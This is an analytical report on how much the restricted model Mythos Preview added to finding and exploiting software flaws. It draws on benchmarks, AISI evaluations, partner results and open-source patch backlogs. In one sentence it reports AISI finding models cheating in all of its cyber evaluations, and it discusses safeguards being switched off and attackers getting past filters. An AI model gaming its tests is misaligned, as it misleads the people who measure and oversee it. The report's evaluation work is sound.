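| Claude Opus 5 | Public service | 38.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Public service | 29.4% | 83.3% |
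| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 24.4% | 76.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open-weight | 16.0% | 82.6% |
| Mythos, in Claude Security | Finished results only | 13.9% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open-weight | 6.7% | 88.9% |

These figures compare a product with models, so they are weaker evidence against Mythos than a direct comparison of models would be. Claude Security looks for many classes of flaw at once, while Semgrep prompted the other models directly. Semgrep also used an AI judge to score Mythos and fixed matching rules to score the rest, and it says the choice of rule changed its numbers enough to justify rerunning the tests. GLM 5.2's lead over Mythos is about three flaws out of 144, which a different scoring rule could easily erase. Opus 5's lead of about 35 flaws is much harder to attribute to differences in testing or scoring.

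Semgrep's researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses. Its recall was 6.5 times as high in the best harness as in the worst, and in one of the three it did worse than Mythos. The researchers conclude that the harness matters more than the model, but their figures make the two effects look about equally large, since the best of the models they prompted directly had 5.7 times the recall of the worst. *Will It Mythos?* found instead that full-featured coding agents did no better than a very basic harness.

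If a company is considering buying Claude Security to find this class of flaw, the benchmark is a good reason to try something else. It is weaker evidence about what restricting access to Mythos adds, because an attacker with direct access could give the model a better harness and a narrower task.

### Choosing flaws that one model has already found

A replication test uses only flaws that the restricted model has already found, so that model starts with a perfect score. Suppose two models each find any given flaw half the time. If a tester collects flaws that the first model found and tests the second model on them, the second will find half. The first model then appears to score 100% and the second 50%, even though the first would also find only half if the tester ran it again on the same flaws.

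This problem fully applies to *Will It Mythos?*, because the developer counts Mythos Preview as having found all nine flaws. Public models' score of four out of nine might mean that they are less than half as good at finding flaws, or that they would have found different flaws in the same code.

The choice of flaws can bias the comparison in either direction. The developer used Opus 4.7 to vet the flaws and kept only those the model could understand when pointed to them, which removed any flaw that was entirely beyond public models. Anthropic presumably chose its published examples because they were impressive, so public models might do better on more ordinary flaws. Telling a model that a file contains a flaw also helps it, while a small budget limits it. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these factors.

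The samples are also tiny. If a model finds four out of nine flaws, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 19% to 73%. Three failures in three attempts don't rule out a success rate as high as 63%, because a model with that rate would fail all three about one time in twenty. More runs on the same flaws only partly solve the problem. David and Gervais made 54 attempts, but on only six flaws, and another six might have given a very different result.

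These tests also become harder to repeat over time. The flaws and their fixes have been public since the spring of 2026, so later models may have been trained on descriptions of them. If a model from December finds the OpenBSD flaw, it may be reproducing the published answer.

AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc all sell systems built around other companies' models, and all three concluded that the system matters more than the model. They may well be right, and each disclosed much of its method and some results unfavorable to its argument. But their agreement would be stronger evidence if one of them stood to lose from that conclusion. Anthropic has the opposite interest, because its decision to restrict Mythos Preview is easier to justify if no other model comes close to it.

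### The UK institute's comparison with GPT-5.5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which sells no competing product, had access to both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, on the expert-level tasks in AISI's set of short security exercises, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Opus 4.7 48.6%. In the 32-step simulated attack, the results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview differed by only one run in ten.

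Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* described GPT-5.5 and Mythos as tied on all of AISI's evaluations. Because GPT-5.5 was already on sale to the public, this looked like strong evidence against the case for restriction. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

It later became clear that the comparison was flawed, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Project Glasswing's partners received. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer version, which completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

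Six runs against three is still weak evidence by itself, because two equally good models would differ by at least three runs about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result and the exploit benchmarks add to that evidence.

Some of AISI's tests had also become too easy to separate the two models, which may still differ greatly in ability. On the six longest tasks in the set of short exercises, which AISI thinks would take an expert eight hours or more, the newer Mythos Preview succeeded every time. GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its token limit.

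Neither simulated network had anyone defending it, and the model began each attack already inside. AISI therefore measured how well a model moves through a weak network, which is a different skill from finding unknown flaws in well-tested software, as Mozilla did with Mythos Preview. Equal scores on the simulation would not have shown that two models were equally good at Mozilla's task.

Any lead Mythos Preview had on the 32-step attack was brief. By July, four publicly available closed models had completed it, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks such abilities come from general improvements in programming and in working independently. If so, every developer that builds a better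 general model will also produce these abilities, even without aiming to.

### Building exploits from known flaws

Mythos Preview's lead was widest in turning a known flaw into a working exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's results on three benchmarks. All five authors work at Anthropic, but university researchers led the work on two of the benchmarks.

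ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs a web page's code. The model receives the flawed version and the patch and must write an exploit, and software checks how much control the exploit achieves. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 flaws. No other model reached it in the same harness, though one did on two flaws in a proprietary harness.

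ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other software. Given two hours per task, Mythos Preview built a working exploit for the intended flaw in 157 tasks, and Opus 4.6 in 15. Many of the flaws cannot be turned into such an exploit. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's creators estimate that 60 to 70% can, so Mythos Preview succeeded on somewhat more than a quarter of the feasible tasks.

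The third benchmark, Anthropic's SCONE-bench, covers smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The models had to find the flaws as well as exploit them. Across 12 contracts, Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next model. With so few contracts, one or two valuable ones could account for most of that gap.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, which put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend (range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, so the index supports Anthropic's claim about that ability. Epoch AI considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws for the same money, because Project Glasswing also greatly increased spending on the search.

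The lead in exploit building matters even if public models are just as good at finding flaws. ExploitBench's setup resembles the days after a vendor publishes a patch, when many users have not yet installed it. An attacker who can quickly turn the patch into an exploit can threaten those users without finding a new flaw.

### Public services and open weights by late 2026

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing unit, ran ExploitBench on Kimi K3, then among the strongest open-weight models. It scored 32.2% and reached the highest level of control on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models scored 76.2% and reached that level on 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did complete the 32-step attack, but it averaged only 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the US models.

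The leading US models' 20 flaws nearly match Mythos Preview's 21 from three months earlier, but the two institutes had switched off the US models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Whether openly available models had caught up with Mythos Preview by July therefore depends on the kind of open access. Closed models with public versions had the underlying ability, but attackers had to get past the filters to use it. The downloadable model had no filters but was still far behind at building exploits.

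Restricted models also improved. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, Epoch AI lists Opus 4.8 at 16.6%, Mythos Preview at 29.2% and Mythos 5 at 36.7%. Anthropic reported 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 in late 2026. A replication test based on flaws from April can show whether attackers now have the capabilities Mythos Preview had, and so whether there is still any point in restricting that model, but it can't show whether they have those of Mythos 5.2.

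Comparing raw ability has also become less useful for the newest models, because the public already has a filtered form of Mythos 5.2, called Fable 5.2. The important measures now are how much security work the filters block for honest users and how often attackers get around them.

### Designing a fair test

A better test would include the restricted model and use code that none of the models has searched. Each model would get the same budget, because giving each the same number of runs would hide Mythos Preview's higher price. Experts would then check every report without knowing which model had produced it, and the confirmed flaws would form a common pool.

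Suppose the restricted model finds 40 real flaws and the public model finds 30, with 20 found by both. The pool then holds 50 flaws, of which the restricted model found 80% and the public model 60%. A replication test using only the restricted model's 40 flaws would score the restricted model at 100% and the public model at 50%, widening the gap from 20 percentage points to 50.

Attackers can already find 30 of the flaws in the pool with the public model. Restricting access protects another 20, which only the restricted model found. Partners have a reason to use both models, because only the public one found 10 of the flaws. Semgrep saw a hint in April that models find different flaws, when Opus 4.6 did well on the whole FreeBSD file and badly on the OpenBSD one, and Qwen did the reverse.

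The test would need many more flaws than anyone has used to compare Mythos Preview with public models. A tester needs about 90 flaws per model to detect a difference between success rates of 50% and 70% with reasonable reliability, or somewhat fewer if both models attempt the same ones. The test would also need plenty of sound code, including repaired versions of flawed functions, to measure precision. David and Gervais recommend this, and also that testers publish their rules for when to stop searching, because one lucky run costs far less than a whole campaign.

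Testers should run each model in a harness that suits it, and also run all the models in one shared harness to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. They should report separate results for finding flaws, building exploits and writing fixes, with safeguards on and off. Someone also has to read the transcripts, because a high score may come from a shortcut that wouldn't work on a real system. In July AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

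Only someone with access to the restricted model can test it against open models. Partners could do this, but they have had little reason to. Cloudflare tried Mythos Preview on its own code and described what the model could do instead of comparing it with earlier models. It thought a like-for-like comparison would be difficult because Mythos Preview did such a different kind of work.

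## What organisations with privileged access gained

Partners who ran the restricted model on their own software did not know in advance which flaws were there, so their results are better evidence about real security work than those of a replication test. But most reported only what they found with the model, and measuring what they gained also requires knowing what they would have found in the same weeks without it.

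### Firefox: 22 flaws, then 271

Anthropic, rather than Mozilla, ran the first search of Firefox. Its researchers approached Mozilla with more than a dozen flaws and tests that reproduced them, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic sent 112 reports in total, and the other 90 or so described ordinary bugs such as crashes and logic errors (Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026)).

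Mozilla's engineers then built their own harness on top of their fuzzing tools, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. The harness let the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw and drop any it could not reproduce. In earlier experiments, GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 had only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to be useful. The engineers ran many copies of the new system at once, each searching one file, and connected it to Mozilla's process for removing duplicates, ranking reports and shipping fixes.

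By the time Mythos Preview found the 271 flaws, Mozilla had changed the model, the harness and the people running the search, and probably the budget. Mozilla credits both the models and the harness but does not say how much each contributed.

The missing number is how many flaws Opus 4.6 would have found in the new harness with the same budget. If we call it *X*, then

271 / 22 = (*X* / 22) × (271 / *X*).

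The left side is about 12.3. On the right, the first factor covers the harness, the budget and the people, and the second is the model effect. The model effect would be 4.5 if *X* were 60, but only 1.4 if *X* were 200. Mozilla gives no count, but it says that Opus 4.6 found "an impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities in early trials of the harness, so *X* was probably not tiny.

Mozilla's figures for April do set a rough upper limit on what the restricted model added. The company fixed 423 security flaws in that month's releases:

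| Where the flaws came from | Fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, in other releases | About 37 |
| Other models in the same harness | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview found about 308 of the 423 flaws Mozilla fixed in April. If nobody could have found any of those 308 that month without it, and Mozilla's other work would have continued unchanged, the model raised April's fixes from about 115 to 423, or to about 3.7 times as many. Opus 4.6 would probably have found some of the same flaws, which would make the true effect smaller.

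Even 115 fixes in a month would have been far more than usual for Mozilla, which had fixed 20 to 30 flaws in a typical month of 2025 and 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026.

We can't work out *X* from the roughly 37 flaws that other models found in April. Mozilla doesn't say how long it ran those models, and their count leaves out any flaw that Mythos Preview reported first. Mythos Preview's count also leaves out the flaws that Opus 4.6 found in an earlier search of Firefox, because Mozilla had already fixed them.

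Differences in severity don't explain the gap between the two rounds. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, about 13 times the 14 from the first round. But someone who counted only CVEs, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, would think that Mythos Preview had found much less than Opus 4.6. The first round produced 22 CVEs. Firefox 150 had three CVEs covering 316 internally found flaws, because Mozilla groups flaws that it finds itself.

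The gain was mainly in finding more flaws, rather than new kinds of flaws. An elite human researcher could have found all the flaws Mozilla saw. The model also tried one type of attack many times, but these attempts failed because Mozilla had already changed its design in response to reports from security researchers.

### The parts of an observed gain

An increase like Mozilla's can come from a better model, a better harness, more money for running the search, or more effort from the people who direct it, check the reports and write the fixes. Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. A company with privileged access tends to get all four at once, because a famous new model is a good reason to give the security team more staff and a bigger budget.

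The model and the harness also affect each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Opus 4.6 finds 22 flaws with a simple harness and 90 with a good one, while Mythos Preview finds 40 and 271. Mythos Preview then finds 1.8 times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 with the simple harness and 3.0 times as many with the good one, so there is no single correct share of the credit for the model. The useful figure is the difference between the models in the harness that an organisation would use.

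Only the model effect depends on having the restricted model. A developer can also share a good harness, pay for tokens or send engineers to help people who use a public model. Anthropic's partners got several of these at once. When Anthropic expanded the programme, it said that partners had exchanged methods and worked with outside firms that checked the model's findings. In May, it began offering qualifying customers' security teams the tools that partners had used with Mythos Preview, for use with public models.

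### XBOW changed only the model

XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, ran the cleanest comparison. It restored versions of open-source web applications that had known flaws, then ran its agents against them using different models. An agent could take up to 80 actions, such as running a script, and passed only if it confirmed a way to exploit the flaw. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could also read the source code.

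How much a 42% cut in misses increases the number of flaws found depends on how many Opus 4.6 missed. If it missed 40 out of 100, Mythos Preview would miss about 23 and find 77 instead of 60, a gain of 28%. The same cut would produce a twelvefold increase only if Opus 4.6 had missed about 96 out of 100. It may well have missed most of the flaws in code as thoroughly tested as Firefox, so we can't work out *X* from XBOW's result. But the result does show that a real improvement in the model can produce a fairly modest increase in findings.

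Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, was smaller. When Ziegler adjusted for estimated running cost, Mythos Preview was no longer the best model on XBOW's benchmarks, and he concludes that it is often better to let GPT-5.5 work for as long as it needs. SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* also puts GPT-5.5 ahead, but says the comparison used a fixed token budget. This seems to be a mistake, because Ziegler praises Mythos Preview's precision "token-for-token" and finds it lacking only on cost.

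For an organisation that pays for its own usage, much of the model effect may therefore disappear if it spends the same amount on a public model. This matters less to a partner with free credits. It also matters less when time is short, because a company racing to fix its software before attackers get an equally capable model may be willing to pay more for faster results.

Mythos Preview did better outside web applications. XBOW's testers found that, compared with earlier models, it reported more real bugs and fewer false alarms in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. It also found real flaws in one especially difficult part of the V8 engine, where earlier approaches had produced many reports but no real flaws. These results are hard to reconcile with Schneier's flat statement that it was no better than other models at finding flaws.

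Mythos Preview was worse at some other tasks. When XBOW asked models whether a script was safe to run against a customer's live site, Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time and Opus 4.6 was right 81.2% of the time. Mythos Preview tended to follow rules literally and miss their purpose. XBOW sells the system around the models and switches between them, so it benefits if customers believe no single model is enough. But it had no obvious reason to understate the improvement in a model it could use itself.

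### Cloudflare and the same bugs

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories. It found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's May update on Project Glasswing. Cloudflare's team considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

Other leading models found "a fair number" of the same bugs when Cloudflare ran them through the same harness, but they often described a bug well without showing whether an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack and test whether the attack worked. Cloudflare says this made Mythos Preview's reports much quicker to judge, since a working demonstration leaves less room for doubt.

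So the model effect at Cloudflare was partly a saving in staff time, which a count of bugs doesn't measure. The effect's share of the 2,000 can't be determined, because "a fair number" could mean 200 or 1,200. The comparison also somewhat favoured Mythos Preview, because Cloudflare had used that model to adapt its harness to the model's strengths and then ran the other models in the same harness.

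Much of Cloudflare's advice would help a company that has only public models. Cloudflare found that a single coding agent usefully covers perhaps a tenth of one percent of a large repository before its context window fills up. Its harness runs about fifty agents at a time, each looking for one type of flaw in one part of the code. A separate agent, with different instructions, then tries to disprove each finding. Cloudflare published this design, so other defenders can copy it without joining Glasswing.

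### curl had already used other AI tools

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, got much less from Mythos Preview. Someone else ran the model for them and sent a report in May that listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

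Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months. Epoch AI takes the result as a sign that earlier AI systems had found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find there. That is plausible, but any tool looks weaker when others have already searched the program. If two tools each independently find 80% of a program's 100 flaws, the first will find 80 and the second will add only 16. The curl result is therefore more useful for deciding whether to run one more scan than for judging which model is stronger.

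A later scan suggests that the May report did not find all of curl's flaws. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced free scans by the company's strongest models for projects that sign up. By early November, curl had judged 25 of the scanner's 34 published reports, confirming six as low-severity vulnerabilities and rejecting 19, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The models had changed since May, and the code may have changed too. But neither scan has so far led to a confirmed flaw above low severity, so curl would probably have lost little by waiting for public access.

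### Palo Alto Networks used three models at once

Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 of its products in about a month and found 75 flaws, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026). The company's *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) lists 26 CVEs covering the 75 flaws, compared with fewer than five CVEs in a typical month. The increase is therefore at least fivefold by CVEs and at least sevenfold by flaws.

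But the company had used Mythos Preview, the public Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, and gave no separate count for each, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Opus 4.7 alone would have found most of the 75 or only a few. Lee Klarich, the company's chief product officer, said Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were similarly powerful but tended to find different types of flaws.

This was also the company's first full scan of its products with these models, so it was finding flaws that had built up over years. Comparing that count with a monthly average, which reflects the normal rate of discovery, exaggerates the lasting gain. A second scan will have fewer old flaws to find, though better methods may turn up some that the first one missed.

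About 30% of the models' findings were false positives. If that figure applies to the whole scan, staff sorted through about 107 reports to get 75 real flaws. The rate varied widely and fell as engineers gave the models more information about the products, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. Precision therefore depends partly on the harness, which Klarich said his team had spent "a tremendous amount of time" building. Cisco, another launch partner, similarly wrote that a leading model's claims are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless".

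### Did a surge in spending cause the jump?

Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Because organisations often publish a flaw some time after finding it, Epoch AI expected the figures to keep rising.

The timing fits the arrival of Mythos Preview, but it fits an increase in money and attention equally well. Anthropic was giving its partners credits, OpenAI was subsidising similar work, and security teams had read that attackers would soon have such models. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them.

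Comparing Glasswing organisations with similar ones outside it, as Mosk attempted with Chinese technology firms, would control for a general rise in attention, but not for the free credits or Anthropic's help, which outsiders didn't get. Controlling for those would require a group with the same credits and help but only a public model, which Anthropic never set up.

Organisations without access to a restricted model could still fix many vulnerabilities once they had a ready-made harness and a reason to use it. In the spring, Anthropic released Claude Security, which uses the publicly available Opus 4.7, to business customers. Within three weeks, they had used the model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. We can't compare this with Glasswing's results, because the customers' code was probably much easier to search than a browser or an operating system.

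Epoch AI also cites an Anthropic test in which models have to find a flaw in open-source code and make the program crash. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time, and Opus 4.8, a later public model, 61.5%. Mythos Preview therefore had 39% fewer misses, close to XBOW's 42%, although the tests and the public models differ. These are only two results, and one comes from the company that sells both models, but they suggest that Mythos Preview was clearly better at finding flaws, though by much less than the headline ratios from Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks.

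| Comparison | What changed | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, 22 flaws and 271 | Model, harness, people, probably money | No single part |
| XBOW, same limit on actions | Model | The model effect on web applications |
| XBOW, same estimated cost | Model and running time | The model effect for a buyer on a fixed budget |
| Cloudflare, other models in its harness | Model | The model effect, but without a count |
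| curl, after other AI tools | One more tool | What Mythos Preview adds when it comes last |
| Palo Alto Networks, one scan and a usual month | Models, harness, money, effort | No single part |
| Epoch AI, 21 organisations before and after | Models, harness, money, effort, public attention | No single part |
| Anthropic's crash test | Model | The model effect on open-source code |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of effort. A company could measure this effect by giving the same model's reports to a large team and a small one, and counting how many real flaws each confirmed and fixed.

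### What the recipients' reports leave out

Mozilla, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks do not say how many tokens they used or how many hours their staff worked, so outsiders cannot calculate the cost per flaw or compare it with the cost of using a public model. Only some of the original 50 or so partners have published results, and those with disappointing results had less reason to publish. Epoch AI warns that partners with free credits are not neutral. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare also sell protection against the attacks they describe.

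The model's severity ratings may also be too high. In Anthropic's scans of open-source code, outside security firms or Anthropic checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, compared Claude's and maintainers' ratings of the same flaws in September. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If partners' totals rest on the model's own ratings, they may overstate the number of serious flaws to a similar degree.

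The public record contains a few signs of what people would have found without privileged access. Garrity identified 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. By November, Anthropic had marked about 1,650 of the 7,349 findings in its public ledger (22%) as duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck attributes the increase to other people finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited for review. Some of the duplicates could instead be repeats within Anthropic's own list. But if VulnCheck is right about at least half of them, people without privileged access found at least a tenth of the listed flaws within months.

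In April Anthropic promised to report publicly on the programme within 90 days, and it did so in May. Its update gave totals and a few examples, and Anthropic said much more detail would follow once users had installed the patches. The ledger does not provide that detail, because it covers only Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that it leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) gives a figure of more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, but that is a total for the whole initiative and does not show how many of those flaws a public model would have missed.

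The partners' results also provide almost no evidence about the exclusivity effect. Palo Alto Networks knew of no attacks that used any of its 75 flaws, and VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. These low numbers could mean that the fixes came in time, or that attackers would never have found most of the flaws.

Mozilla could still settle much of the argument about the model effect. It has the old Firefox code, the harness and a list of the 271 flaws, so it could run Opus 4.6 on that code with the budget it gave Mythos Preview and have its engineers check every report. The number of real flaws Opus 4.6 found would be *X*.

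## How long the head start lasts and how much gets fixed

In one release, Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in its software. Most maintainers of the other software the model searched have been much slower. A head start helps only to the extent that vendors fix flaws and users install the fixes before attackers catch up.

### When repair is the limit

A simple model shows how the repair rate and the head start work together:

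flaws fixed = the smaller of (flaws found) and (repair rate × head start).

Suppose a vendor can repair 10 flaws a week and has a head start of 20 weeks, so it can fix at most 200. If its AI model finds 150, the vendor can fix them all with time to spare. If the model finds 400 or even 800, the vendor still fixes only 200. Once the model finds more than 200 flaws, the vendor can fix more of them only with a longer head start or faster repairs.

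In the 100-flaw example, the chosen vendor found 80 flaws but could fix only 60. With a restricted model that found 90, it would still have fixed only 60, and if attackers had obtained that model, 36 flaws would have been exposed instead of 32.

Finding more flaws can still help if the vendor fixes the worst ones first. But that requires reliable severity ratings, and Claude rated nine in ten flaws as high or critical in the comparison with maintainers' ratings.

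Extra reports can also slow repairs down. Checking reports, preparing fixes and shipping them are now the scarce steps, Pesoli and colleagues argue. Suppose maintainers have *H* hours a week, spend *t* hours checking each report and *f* hours fixing each real flaw, and a share *p* of the reports are real. Each week they can fix

*H* / (*f* + *t*/*p*) flaws.

If maintainers have ten hours a week and spend one hour checking each report and four fixing each real flaw, they fix about 2.0 flaws a week when 90% of reports are real and about 1.2 when only 24% are. Curl had confirmed 24% of the scanner reports it had judged by early November.

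Users also need time to install fixes before the head start ends. Anthropic normally gives them about 45 days after a patch is released before it publishes details of the flaw. If they need all of that time, a four-month head start leaves vendors about two and a half months to produce fixes, and an eight-month head start leaves about six and a half.

### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

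Anthropic's scans of open-source software show where flaws pile up. By 22 May 2026, it had used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 projects. The model reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. These are the figures for that more serious group:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Assessed by outside security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
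| Found to be real | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The rows aren't successive steps for every flaw, because Anthropic sent some reports without assessing them first, sometimes at the maintainers' request. It had sent 1,129 of these unassessed reports, including 175 about flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. It had not yet reported 827 confirmed flaws.

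If the remaining flaws are confirmed at the same rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 will turn out to be high or critical. Maintainers had patched 75, about 2% of that number. They had patched 14% of the serious flaws they had been told about, which is a fairer measure of their work.

Maintainers seem to have put the serious flaws first. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes totals for all severities on the same day of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. Excluding the serious flaws, maintainers had patched 22 of 1,066, or about 2%.

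Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still early in the 90 days that its policy normally allows before it publishes a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches and probably misses some. Maintainers were also overloaded. Several told Anthropic they were very short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they could design patches.

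Anthropic also said that a high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average. It did not say how it calculated the figure. If the average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out every flaw still waiting, so a short average is possible despite the backlog.

### The count in November

Five months later, there is enough data to test those explanations. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows totals for 2 November, which cover all severities and include findings from other Claude models.

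| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

The first explanation was partly right, since the number of patches rose more than sixfold. But the 90 days had run out in August for everything Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. The true share could be somewhat higher if some of the early reports were false alarms or duplicates.

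Unannounced fixes can't account for most of the reported flaws that have no known patch. For maintainers to have fixed half of what Anthropic reported, Anthropic would have to have missed about 1,900 patches, three times as many as it knows of. Most maintainers weren't ignoring the reports either, since they had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087. The most likely main explanation is that maintainers are overloaded, though some may have judged a flaw real but not worth fixing.

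Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 149. If each of the original 281 projects had fixed one flaw every two weeks, they would have patched about 140 a week. The two-week average is therefore a poor guide to how fast open-source software as a whole gets repaired.

Checking is a bottleneck too. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of these had reached maintainers. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting because of limited capacity. It had also sent maintainers 3,225 findings directly, some of which may be false alarms. Direct reporting is faster, but it leaves the checking to maintainers, who also have to write the fixes.

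Critics have used a lower patch count. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's figure of 217 fixes after seven months. VulnCheck also calculates that Anthropic added 11,813 findings between early September and early November, while fixes rose by only 15. According to KIberblick, 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 also includes flaws that maintainers have patched but that have a different status there. The larger figure is the better count of patches, and the rise of 15 may reflect how Anthropic updates its ledger more than how fast maintainers work. But even 629 is only an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported.

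Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also took the ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws first, but under this definition they are no evidence of how many of the listed flaws people without privileged access had found. They do show that Anthropic added to the overload by reporting many of the same bugs more than once.

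### Companies that repair their own code

Business customers using Claude Security and the public Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is about 700 a week, roughly 30 times the rate at which open-source maintainers later fixed the flaws Anthropic reported. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies owning the code they fix, so they can change it as soon as they confirm a flaw. An outside finder has to write a report and wait for a maintainer, who is often a volunteer.

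The comparison shows that who does the repairs can matter far more than which model finds the flaws. It doesn't show that Opus 4.7 is the better model. Anthropic did not say how many customers took part or how serious the flaws were, and fixing easy flaws in a company's internal software protects fewer people than fixing one in an encryption library. Mozilla also repaired its own code quickly with the restricted model.

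Glasswing's partners mostly own the code they search, so they may be more like the business customers than the volunteers. In their first month, they and Anthropic found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, but Anthropic has not published how many the partners fixed. As signs of faster repair, it reported that Microsoft expected its monthly number of patches to keep growing for some time and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Neither statement shows what share of the new findings the company had dealt with.

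OpenAI also said in June that its models found flaws faster than defenders could fix them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). To address this in open-source software, it launched Patch the Planet, a programme in which security engineers check findings before maintainers see them and then help write and test the patches. OpenAI says the security firm Trail of Bits committed its whole research organisation to the first phase.

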